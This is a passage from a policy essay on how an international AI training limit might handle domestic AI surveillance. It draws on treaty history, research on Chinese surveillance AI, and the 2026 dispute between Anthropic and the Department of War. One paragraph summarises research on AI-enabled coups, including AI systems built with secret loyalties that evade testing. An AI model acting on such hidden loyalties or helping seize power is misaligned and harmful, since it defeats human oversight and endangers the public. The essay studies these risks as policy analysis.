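| Limit and reward of 2 after compliance, no ban | 0 | 5 | Any |

Giving the reward in advance wastes most of it, because a state can take it and then cheat. The last row weakens the case for linkage. If the other side is willing to give a reward worth 2 a year, it can remove the incentive to cheat on the limit by asking only for compliance with the limit. If it also asks for the ban, part of the reward has to offset the ban. Linkage therefore helps the limit only if the reward would not be on offer without the ban, which could happen if, for example, Congress refused to allow chip sales to a government that spied on everyone.

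The numbers are invented. The model assumes that the rival notices every breach within a year, never forgives one, and would really give up the limit because of surveillance. It also assumes that the gain from cheating stays constant, though an AI breakthrough could raise it suddenly.

It also leaves out false accusations. Suppose a compliant government still sees a 10 per cent chance each year that a dispute over surveillance will end the agreement. It has to multiply its discount factor by 0.9, because future rewards are worth less if the agreement may not last long enough to provide them. A government with a discount factor of 0.65 would otherwise keep the limit and the ban, but the added risk lowers its discount factor to 0.585, and it breaks them.

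A government whose voters want a ban might gain 1 a year from it, which would lower that government's threshold to 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33. But both sides have to comply, so the agreement is only as strong as the commitment of the government that dislikes the ban more.

### What human rights treaties have changed

Most human rights treaties impose domestic obligations but offer no reward for compliance and little penalty for violations. Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years, using ratings of genocide, torture, fair trials and civil liberty, and the share of men in parliament. She controlled for wars, income, population, democracy and each country's earlier record. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices than these factors predicted. Countries that ratified the Genocide Convention had worse ratings than predicted in one of her models but not in another.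 She found no significant difference for most of the other worldwide treaties.

Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty lets a government declare its support for rights while giving up almost nothing, which can relieve the pressure on it to change. She does not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be more willing to join, and monitors may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined.

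Governments were much warier of commitments that let others challenge them. The UN Convention Against Torture has an optional article, Article 21, that lets other parties file complaints against a state that accepts it. Hathaway found that among countries scoring at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, the ratification rate for the convention was 49 per cent where torture was rarest and 51 per cent where it was worst. The acceptance rates for Article 21 were 42 per cent and 2 per cent.

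Vreeland (2008) reports in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* that dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture than those that do not. By one measure, no dictatorship without torture ratified it between 1985 and 1996, while those with frequent torture ratified it at a rate of 5.8 per cent a year.

Vreeland traces this to political parties. A dictator who allows several parties meets more open dissent and tortures more people to contain it. But the parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one for a government to make, partly because it can join without exposing itself to complaints. Of 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996, 38 ratified the convention, but only five accepted both Article 21 and Article 22, which allows complaints from individuals. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign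 the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) found that authoritarian governments that signed lasted longer in office and faced less opposition at home, so signing may help a ruler who has no plans to comply.

Joining a human rights treaty can have consequences a ruler didn't expect. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request, and Britain's highest court relied on the convention when it ruled that he had no immunity from extradition for torture. The British government eventually sent him home on health grounds.

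Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui raise the possibility in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) that activists can also use an insincere promise against the government that made it. Beth Simmons, whose study of monetary promises found that legal commitments mattered, made the fullest case for this in her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that human rights treaties improve conduct mainly in countries between dictatorship and secure democracy, where people have a reason to demand rights and some means to do it, such as courts, parties and protest. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, while people in stable autocracies lack the means to demand them.

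Neither the United States nor China fits her middle group well. In 2008 about 300 Chinese citizens published Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that cited the UN human rights covenants their government had signed. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of the organisers, to eleven years in prison. Americans have independent courts, but even they may not help against secret surveillance. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages.

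### Whether repression has become worse or easier to see

All these comparisons depend on measuring repression, which governments try to hide. Suppose police in one country beat 100 prisoners in 1985, and monitors hear of 20 cases. Twenty years later the police beat 60 prisoners, but the monitors have better access and hear of 50. Recorded abuse has more than doubled even though actual abuse has fallen. If the country ratified a treaty in between, the treaty will appear to have done harm.

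Fariss (2017) argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that states' human rights records have been judged by an increasingly strict standard. The Journalist's Resource, summarising his earlier work, lists three causes: monitors have more and better information, can enter more countries, and have become stricter about what counts as a good record. Once Fariss corrects for the changing standard, countries that have ratified human rights treaties show more respect for rights, whereas earlier studies had found less.

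His correction is controversial. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, reply that his model gives much more weight to mass killings, which are rare, than to torture and political imprisonment, which are common. A decline in genocide could then look like a general improvement. Fariss (2019) defends his approach in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, treating killings and lesser abuses as parts of one process of repression. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, suggest that bias may also come from the people who turn monitors' reports into scores.

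Cingranelli and Filippov's objection matters for a surveillance ban because reading private messages is much closer to the common, less visible abuses than to genocide. A link between ratification and better conduct might also only reflect which governments choose to join. The safest conclusion is that Hathaway's results do not show that treaties make repression worse, and Fariss's do not show that a weakly enforced ban would stop a determined government.

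### Trade agreements with rights conditions

Trade agreements can offer the reward that human rights treaties lack. Hafner-Burton, in *Trading Human Rights* (2005), separates "hard" agreements, under which a partner can lose benefits for violating rights, from "soft" ones, which only mention rights. She compared 177 states from 1972 to 2002 on a five-level scale of murder, torture and political imprisonment. Members of hard agreements were more likely to reduce repression, while neither soft agreements nor the main human rights treaties had a significant effect.

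The improvement was modest. Hafner-Burton's estimates imply that a state at the second-worst level had a 51 per cent chance of moving to a better level the next year if it belonged to a hard agreement, compared with 44 per cent if it did not. Most states that improved moved up only one level.

Her cases show how this works. In 1998 the European Union (EU) suspended cooperation with Togo over irregular elections, and restored it after Togo adopted a new electoral code and took other agreed steps. Pakistan passed laws against child labour while the EU was considering a ban on some of its exports. The EU told Slovakia that it could not begin membership talks until it treated minorities and the political opposition better, and in 1999 judged that it had done enough. Slovak voters had replaced their government the year before, which also contributed to the improvement.

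All three countries had much smaller economies than the EU. Only 12 per cent of the states in hard agreements had no trade agreement with the EU, so it is difficult to say whether anyone else could get the same results. Zimbabwe gave up the benefits rather than comply. Hafner-Burton says that in dealings with China and Russia, the side offering the benefits lacked the resolve to withhold them.

Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, object that Hafner-Burton's analysis neglects selection effects, since the member states might have improved without the agreements. She had tried to correct for this with a second statistical method and got a similar result, but such corrections are imperfect.

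### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to expand trade. The United States would charge the same low tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other countries, and the Soviet Union would repay part of its wartime debt. That August, the Soviet government introduced a heavy tax on educated people who emigrated, most of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to deny the low tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Congress in support.

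The threat had some effect while the trade agreement was still pending. The Soviet government stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger credited quiet diplomacy with most of the rise in emigration from about 400 in 1968.

In October 1974, Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters about what Moscow would do in return for trade. Jackson released them and told reporters that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied giving any such assurance. Congress then passed the amendment and, in a separate law, limited new credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. Moscow, which had hoped for billions, refused in January 1975 to put the trade agreement into effect.

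Jewish emigration had already fallen to about 21,000 in 1974, and it fell again to about 13,000 in 1975. It then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve SALT II and still hoped for better trade terms. It dropped below 1,000 in 1984, after relations had collapsed over Afghanistan, and passed 70,000 in 1989 under Gorbachev. The amendment was in force throughout these later changes, so it cannot fully explain them. Emigration seems to have followed the wider relationship between the two governments more than the text of the law.

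In the repeated game, the credit limit reduced the reward for complying just as Jackson's announcement made complying politically harder. The Soviet leaders would have had to publicly accept a foreign senator's quota for how many of their citizens could leave.

The same law worked better on Romania, which received normal tariffs in 1975, subject to renewal every year. When Romania introduced its own tax on educated emigrants in 1982, President Reagan announced that he would withdraw the normal tariffs, and Romania dropped the tax. The demand was specific, and Romania already had something to lose. But in 1988 its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave up the normal tariffs rather than accept further American pressure over human rights.

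China also needed its low American tariffs renewed every year. In 1993 President Clinton made the next renewal conditional on progress in human rights, including the treatment of political prisoners. A year later, he said China had not made significant progress overall, but he renewed the low tariffs anyway and dropped the condition. American companies had too much business in China for him to carry out the threat.

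Russia, by contrast, allowed free emigration after the Soviet Union fell, and the Clinton administration certified in 1994 that it met the amendment's conditions. Congress still did not lift the amendment until 2012. A government that saw this has reason to doubt that it would be rewarded for complying.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975, seven months after Moscow rejected the trade agreement, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. They were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European state except Albania and Andorra. The Act was not legally binding. It covered security, economic cooperation, and contacts between people, such as family visits and access to foreign newspapers.

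The Soviet leaders mainly wanted other states to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe. The signatories declared those borders inviolable and agreed to give notice of large military exercises. In exchange, Western European governments insisted on a principle of respect for human rights. Members of the Politburo worried about this, but Gromyko reassured them that "we are masters in our own house", according to the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin.

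The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act negotiated these promises as a package but enforced them separately. When the Soviet Union jailed a dissident, Western governments continued to accept Europe's borders and announce their military exercises, and they raised the case at the follow-up meetings the Act provided for.

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights promises in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act helped to end communist rule. Soviet and Eastern European newspapers printed the text, and citizens began to cite it. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to record violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents followed with Charter 77. Both groups sent reports to Western governments, and the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance. Human rights became a regular subject of East–West diplomacy, so governments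 that wanted trade and recognition from the West had to answer for their conduct at home. In Thomas's account, this pressure strengthened the opposition movements and shaped what reformers such as Gorbachev thought they had to change.

The years just after Helsinki do not fit this account easily. Soviet police arrested Orlov in 1977, and by 1982 arrests and exile had forced his group to disband. The first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, produced a closing document that barely mentioned human rights. The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), argues that outside Poland the organised opposition was tiny, and that the communist establishments of Eastern Europe caused their own collapse through debt, economic failure and loss of nerve once Gorbachev would no longer rescue them.

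Both accounts may be partly right. Dissidents could not have forced Gorbachev to reform a superpower, but when he wanted better relations with the West, the Helsinki process gave Western governments a list of things to ask for. Gorbachev wanted a human rights conference in Moscow, and at the Vienna meeting, which ended in January 1989, Western governments agreed to it only after the Soviet Union had released political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations.

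Helsinki also did little harm to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, a year after a Soviet court sent Orlov to a labour camp. Ignoring the human rights promises did not bring down the security agreements, so the promises had fourteen years to become useful.

### What this implies for versions 3 and 4

Making benefits conditional on domestic changes has worked mostly when one side asked for a specific change it could see, such as the end of a tax, and offered the ruler something he valued more than what he gave up. It has failed when the ruler thought the demand threatened his hold on power, when he could do without the benefit, or when the other side was unwilling to withhold it.

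A ban on AI surveillance under version 3 would face all of these difficulties. Outsiders can't count the messages a ministry reads the way they can count emigrants. China's leaders use surveillance to stay in power, so their loss from giving it up could well exceed the 3 units at which the model breaks down. A ban would also be difficult for the American government. Congress has repeatedly renewed a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including messages to and from Americans. Neither country depends on the other as Slovakia depended on the EU.

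The two governments could reward each other for meeting domestic obligations. The United States could let Chinese companies rent advanced chips by the month in third countries' data centres, and cut off access after a breach. That would suit the model better than selling chips, which a buyer would keep after cheating. China could offer American companies steady supplies of rare earths. But each government would probably do more for the training limit by offering these rewards in return for keeping the limit itself.

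Version 4 would work more like Helsinki. If the rights agreement has its own benefits and its own review meetings, a government that breaks it loses those benefits while the training limit continues. In the model, the threshold for keeping the limit stays at 0.4 however much a government gives up by observing the ban. The ban would still be fragile. Suppose a government gives up 1 a year by complying and receives a reward of 2, but the other side notices a breach only one time in four. Cheating then saves the government 1 and lowers that year's expected reward by only 0.5, so only a government that cared about later years would comply. People in both countries might therefore wait a long time for any protection, as Soviet dissidents did.

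Putting two issues in separate agreements does not guarantee that governments will treat them separately. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which the treaty did not cover, and the vote never took place. Negotiators of version 4 could lower this risk by stating in the training limit that a breach of the rights agreement is not grounds for suspending the limit, though no clause can stop a government from withdrawing.

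An agreement that limits AI training should require states to protect people who report forbidden training runs. Although this is a domestic obligation, it helps other states discover breaches. That breaches would be discovered was only an assumption in the repeated game.

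## How domestic uses of AI could undermine a limit on frontier AI

Other domestic obligations besides whistleblower protection may belong in a limit on AI training. The argument from side effects is that rules on surveillance and repression belong there too, because a government that uses AI to control its population can break the limit more easily or has more reason to. This could happen in several ways, and a ban on AI surveillance is the wrong remedy for most of them.

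### A data centre with a cover story

Suppose a limit exempts security agencies, as version 1 does, and an interior ministry builds a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips to search camera footage. Other governments can see the building from space and know who owns it, but their inspectors may not enter. The ministry then uses the chips for a few months to train a model instead.

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in their draft treaty. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the ceiling in just over a day, and a hundred times the ceiling in about four months. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A state with a large secret project therefore needs an innocent explanation for the building, such as domestic surveillance.

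It is less clear that surveillance needs so many chips. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites an estimate by ChinaFile, an online magazine, that China's central and local governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020. That spending shows strong demand, but it doesn't establish how many AI chips analyse the footage or whether any one agency holds thousands of them. An exempt agency could also use another cover story, such as military simulations.

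Version 2 removes this hiding place by opening the agency's chips to inspection, whatever the agency uses them for. A ban on surveillance would not remove it unless someone could also check the data centre. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners must switch off their chips if the inspecting body cannot be confident that the chips are not doing forbidden work. But the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, so either could keep its own intelligence agency's chips running. To bind security agencies in practice, an agreement would have to deny each government a veto over inspections of its own sites.

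### Police contracts and the AI industry

Surveillance could also speed up a country's AI development. The government pays companies to build surveillance systems and gives them data. The companies use the money and data to make better products, and the industry advances. If it advances far enough, the country could break a limit on frontier AI more quickly, or gain more by doing so.

The best evidence for the early steps comes from Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared companies whose police contracts gave them access to a large network of high-resolution cameras with companies whose contracts gave them access to a small one. Those with more footage went on to release about two more commercial software products over three years. The two groups' output had not differed before the contracts,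 which suggests that the extra data caused the gap. A company can reuse police footage, or algorithms trained on it, in products such as face recognition for shops.

In a second study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether repression itself drives the purchases by matching records of local unrest with government contracts. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather predicted, and got similar results.

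The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect.

Beraja and colleagues also found that two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a seller had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

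The same four economists found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. The imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, though the decline may have had other causes. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, states more firmly that such exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on their access to chips, so its claims about China need independent support.

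None of this research shows that surveillance helps build frontier models. Training a model on footage of faces does not enable it to write code or design a virus. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions and do not claim that China's success in AI is mainly due to repression.

Surveillance may even slow frontier work where chips are scarce, because a chip that is searching camera footage is not available to train a model. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. However, a government that left the agreement could reassign its surveillance chips to training, so they might serve as a useful reserve. Inspectors under version 2 would at least know how many chips the government had, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would also allow yearly limits on chip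 production.

State demand can advance technology in democracies too. Beraja and colleagues point to DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet. A surveillance ban would not affect military demand for AI in either country.

### Engineers who might report a breach

A government that uses AI to read messages and track people by facial recognition may identify an engineer who plans to report a banned training run before she can do so, and scare her colleagues out of speaking up.

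The evidence that AI surveillance deters leaks is indirect. *AI-tocracy* suggests that facial recognition discourages protest, but protesting in public is very different from secretly passing on a document.

It is also unclear how much AI would add to a government's surveillance, because the government would need to watch few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A government can watch a few hundred people without AI, as the KGB watched Sakharov.

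A ban on mass surveillance might not protect the engineer, because monitoring a few hundred staff who have access to secrets is targeted surveillance, and governments of every kind monitor such staff. The ban would better protect people outside the project, such as an electrician who notices how much power a supposedly empty warehouse uses, or a journalist he might call.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes protections that would help both the engineer and the electrician. It cancels any contract that forbids someone to report a violation, covers suppliers and relatives as well as employees, and makes it a breach to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorization. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

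### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have historically depended on people who could refuse an order. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal does not always succeed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders obeyed.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove governments' dependence on human enforcers and allow repression on a far greater scale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, applies the same worry to democracies. He warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

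*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal, so the army using them could believe it is in control. Or a few people, perhaps the leaders of one AI company, could have sole access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Each route is possible in a democracy as well as an autocracy.

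These arguments are about systems that mostly do not exist yet. The closest evidence is from *AI-tocracy*, which found that Chinese police agencies hired fewer staff after buying facial recognition and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This shows that AI can replace some police work, but a smaller force can still refuse to fire on a crowd.

A leader who wants to escape these restraints has a personal reason to break a training limit. In the repeated game, a government gained 2 by cheating on the limit and lost 3 in each later year, so it complied if its discount factor was at least 0.4. If its leader also expects a forbidden model to make his own position safer, and values that at 4, the gain from cheating rises to 6 and the threshold to 6 / (6 + 3), or about 0.67. Once he has replaced the people who could remove him, nobody at home can make him return to the agreement.

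But a limit that holds from the start would also keep him from getting such a model, so this mechanism is partly an argument for a narrow agreement. Scher and colleagues make that argument. They expect that, on the present course, a private company would build the first superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

Existing models could still do some of the damage, and a ban on surveillance would do little to prevent it. Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and making their use elsewhere subject to oversight by courts and legislatures. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and want outside experts to check those systems for hidden loyalties. These rules on domestic use concern force and control over AI systems, which negotiators could overlook if they thought only about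 surveillance.

### Whether repression threatens other countries

An obvious reply to Anthropic is that authoritarianism concerns how a state is run internally and does not by itself make the state a threat to others. The people most likely to suffer from Chinese repression are Chinese. On this view, other governments should judge China by whether it is aggressive. If they treat it as a threat because it is repressive, they risk a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other and both end up less safe.

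This is a good reply to anyone who wants democracies to win an AI race simply because their rival is an autocracy. It is weaker against the argument from side effects, because a government that isn't aggressive might still break a training limit for fear of falling behind.

The reply does nothing to reduce the danger from security exemptions, but that danger has little to do with repression, since a peaceful democracy could use an exempt data centre in the same way. The reply also doesn't remove the danger that frightened engineers will stay silent, because their silence would hide a breach whether the motive was fear or conquest. Police contracts pose a weak threat to the limit whether or not the buyer is aggressive.

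The loss of human restraint is harder to judge. A ruler who uses existing models to stay in power may threaten nobody abroad. But if he trains a model above the limit for the same purpose, he could lose control of it and endanger other countries, even if he means them no harm. The limit exists to prevent that, whatever the model is for.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute in the United States shows how these mechanisms might work in a democracy. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

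The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

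The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording.

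Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. While the cases continued, the rulings kept Anthropic out of defence contracts but let other agencies use its models.

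Anthropic's refusal worked a little like an official's refusal to carry out an order, because the government needed the company's consent to use Claude on those terms. As in Beijing in 1989, one refusal did little to restrain the government when others were willing to step in. The punishment may also have discouraged other companies from objecting publicly. But Anthropic could publish its reasons, sue the government and win at least a temporary court order against it, which no Chinese company could expect to do.

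The dispute shows why China would be unwilling to accept an exemption for American agencies. The department asked Anthropic to trust that it would stay within the law. Under version 1, China would have to trust the same department not to train forbidden models, and it could not negotiate a contract or appeal to an American court. The United States would have to trust China's security agencies in the same way. The dispute was about how the department could use a finished model, so it is not evidence that any American agency has hidden a training run.

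The quarrel also suggests that version 3 would be hard to draft. Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, yet could not agree on a clause, partly because they disagreed about whether existing law was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a law to stop the government from buying such data for bulk analysis. Negotiators from the United States and China would have to settle whether analysing purchased data counts as surveillance, with no shared body of law to start from.

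Amodei has also proposed an international agreement that covers domestic use. He wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and defend one another, and to admit other countries that meet its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. The agreement would be broad, but it is meant to keep democracies ahead and would deny chips to adversaries. Anthropic supports talks with China on safety but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. China would have little reason to accept a training limit that preserved that lead.

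### How treaty monitoring could serve repression

An agreement could also give governments new means of repression. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to have an agency that tracks researchers who work near prohibited subjects and punishes those who do prohibited research. The agreement's technical body could monitor where these researchers work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft also bars parties from allowing anyone to teach or publish prohibited research.

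The number of people affected depends on where officials draw the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist who criticized it could stop her from teaching and claim that the treaty required this because her work was too close to a forbidden subject.

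Some safeguards could be turned against the people they are meant to protect. To prevent misconduct, the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee her interview with foreign inspectors. In a repressive state, this would put officials she fears in the room with her.

The draft also allows parties to check on one another by intercepting signals and conducting cyber operations, as far as international law permits, and forbids them to interfere with these checks or deliberately conceal things. A government might cite these duties as a reason to restrict encrypted messaging, even though they bind states rather than individuals.

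Monitoring would also have to cover more computers if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, and to about 0.6 of a chip after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues call "certainly not morally desirable". The draft's research ban, enforced partly by monitoring researchers, is meant to prevent this.

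Scher and colleagues concede that abuse is possible and propose to limit it through shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Under the draft, for example, computer logs would record who looked at a company's training data, and inspectors would pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The United States and China would both have to agree before their joint council could disable chips remotely, so neither could use that power alone against a domestic opponent.

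Most of these measures protect the secrets of states and companies better than they protect individuals. Researchers may ask which research is forbidden, but the draft's articles on research controls give them no independent court in which to challenge a penalty. The whistleblower clause also wouldn't clearly cover an official who revealed that his agency was using the list of researchers to find dissidents.

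Negotiators could close these gaps without regulating surveillance in general. They could bar governments from using information collected under the treaty for any other purpose, let researchers appeal to a body outside their own government, and protect anyone who reports misuse of the monitoring. These rules would govern domestic use only of powers the treaty created, so version 2 could include them. A government that already tracks its scientists might ignore the rules, but it could no longer claim that the treaty made the tracking necessary.

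## Whether a silent agreement makes its parties complicit or costs it support

If an American official gave Chinese police a treaty's list of AI researchers and this helped them find a dissident, she would share the blame for his arrest. It is less clear that she would share it if the treaty gave the police no help and only failed to cover what they do. Under the moral form of the argument from legitimacy, she would. The practical form is a prediction that voters and legislatures will stop supporting a silent agreement, so it needs different evidence.

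### Rotten compromises

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit proposes one of the strictest tests for agreements with cruel governments. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), a talk about his book of the same name, he calls a compromise rotten if it sets up an inhuman regime or helps to keep one in place. He calls a regime inhuman if it combines cruelty with humiliation, by which he means treating people as if they were not human. He says nobody should make a rotten compromise, "come what may", and warns against agreeing to an inhuman regime "even passively".

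That warning seems to cover silence, but few governments meet the definition. Margalit said at the same event that he did not consider Iran's clerical government inhuman in his sense, though it might be becoming so. Reading everyone's messages probably would not make the Chinese or American government inhuman either. The mass detention of Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region is a much stronger candidate. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police app there flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity.

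Margalit's best-known example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), Margalit argues that Munich was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its terms. A democratic German government could have made the same demand with a respectable argument about self-determination, but Hitler rejected the idea of shared humanity, on which morality rests. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* gives a different reason, that the agreement strengthened the Nazi regime.

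Whether better terms could make an AI treaty with a cruel regime acceptable depends on why such an agreement would be wrong. If some regimes are too evil for any agreement, a treaty with them would be unacceptable even if it banned surveillance. If the wrong lies in strengthening a cruel regime, negotiators can avoid it by controlling what the treaty gives that regime.

Margalit is more willing to accept compromise with Stalin than with Hitler. According to a review in Commonweal, he thinks Stalin's regime was cruel but did not attack morality itself, as Hitler's did. At Yalta in February 1945, Churchill and Roosevelt tacitly agreed to send back Soviet prisoners of war and refugees, whether or not they wanted to go. Starr puts their number at two million in *Cockroaches and Compromise*. Margalit considers Yalta's main aim, the unconditional surrender of Nazi Germany, morally right. But he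 thinks a rotten provision spoils the whole agreement, as a cockroach spoils a bowl of soup.

The agreement required the Allies to carry out the forced returns themselves. In Starr's account, Margalit finds the agreement unacceptable because of this help, not because the Allies stayed silent about Soviet labour camps. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a clause requiring one government to help the other's police.

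### When silence becomes complicity

A young soldier once asked Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. Hugo Slim's review of *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) recounts how this question led her to write the book with the philosopher Robert Goodin.

In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that helps or could help cause it. Someone who overlooks a wrong without affecting it may behave badly but is not complicit. Silence can still contribute, as in Joseph Reagle's example, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, of criminals who commit another crime because they know a witness will not report them.

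Suppose the United States and China sign version 2, which limits training and binds their security agencies. The United States merely tolerates Chinese surveillance if it keeps quiet and the surveillance would have continued unchanged anyway. It assists if it supplies chips that the police use or passes on researchers' names. It might benefit without assisting, because police who read every engineer's messages could stop someone from starting a forbidden training run. By Lepora and Goodin's definition, benefiting this way is not complicity, but an American agency that asked the police for such help would be contributing. China would face the same questions about American surveillance.

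Lepora and Goodin treat blame as a matter of degree. Reagle gives their formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether someone acted freely and what they knew. Suppose a government acts freely and knowingly, so its responsibility is 1, but does not want the repression, so its shared purpose is 0. If the repression scores 100 for badness, the government's blame is 100 times its contribution. Silence that changes nothing contributes 0 and earns no blame. Silence that makes the repression slightly easier, with a contribution of 0.01, scores 1, while supplying the necessary chips, at 0.3, scores 30. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows that good intentions don't remove blame, and that a small contribution to a terrible wrong can matter more than a large contribution to a minor one.

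Silence alone would maintain a repressive government only if the agreement led other states to drop criticism or sanctions that could have weakened that government. States do sometimes drop such pressure. In June 2020 President Trump told the news site Axios that he had held back sanctions over the detention of Uyghurs because he was "in the middle of a major trade deal" with China. The United States imposed sanctions on officials in Xinjiang the following month, half a year after the two governments signed the deal. The sanctions have not ended repression there, so the earlier delay probably did little to maintain it.

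### What recognition gives a ruler

An agreement can also strengthen a ruler by treating him as entitled to act for his country. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that the world treats anyone who controls a state this way, however he came to power. His *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006) discusses four privileges that come with that control, which concern borrowing, treaties, arms and natural resources.

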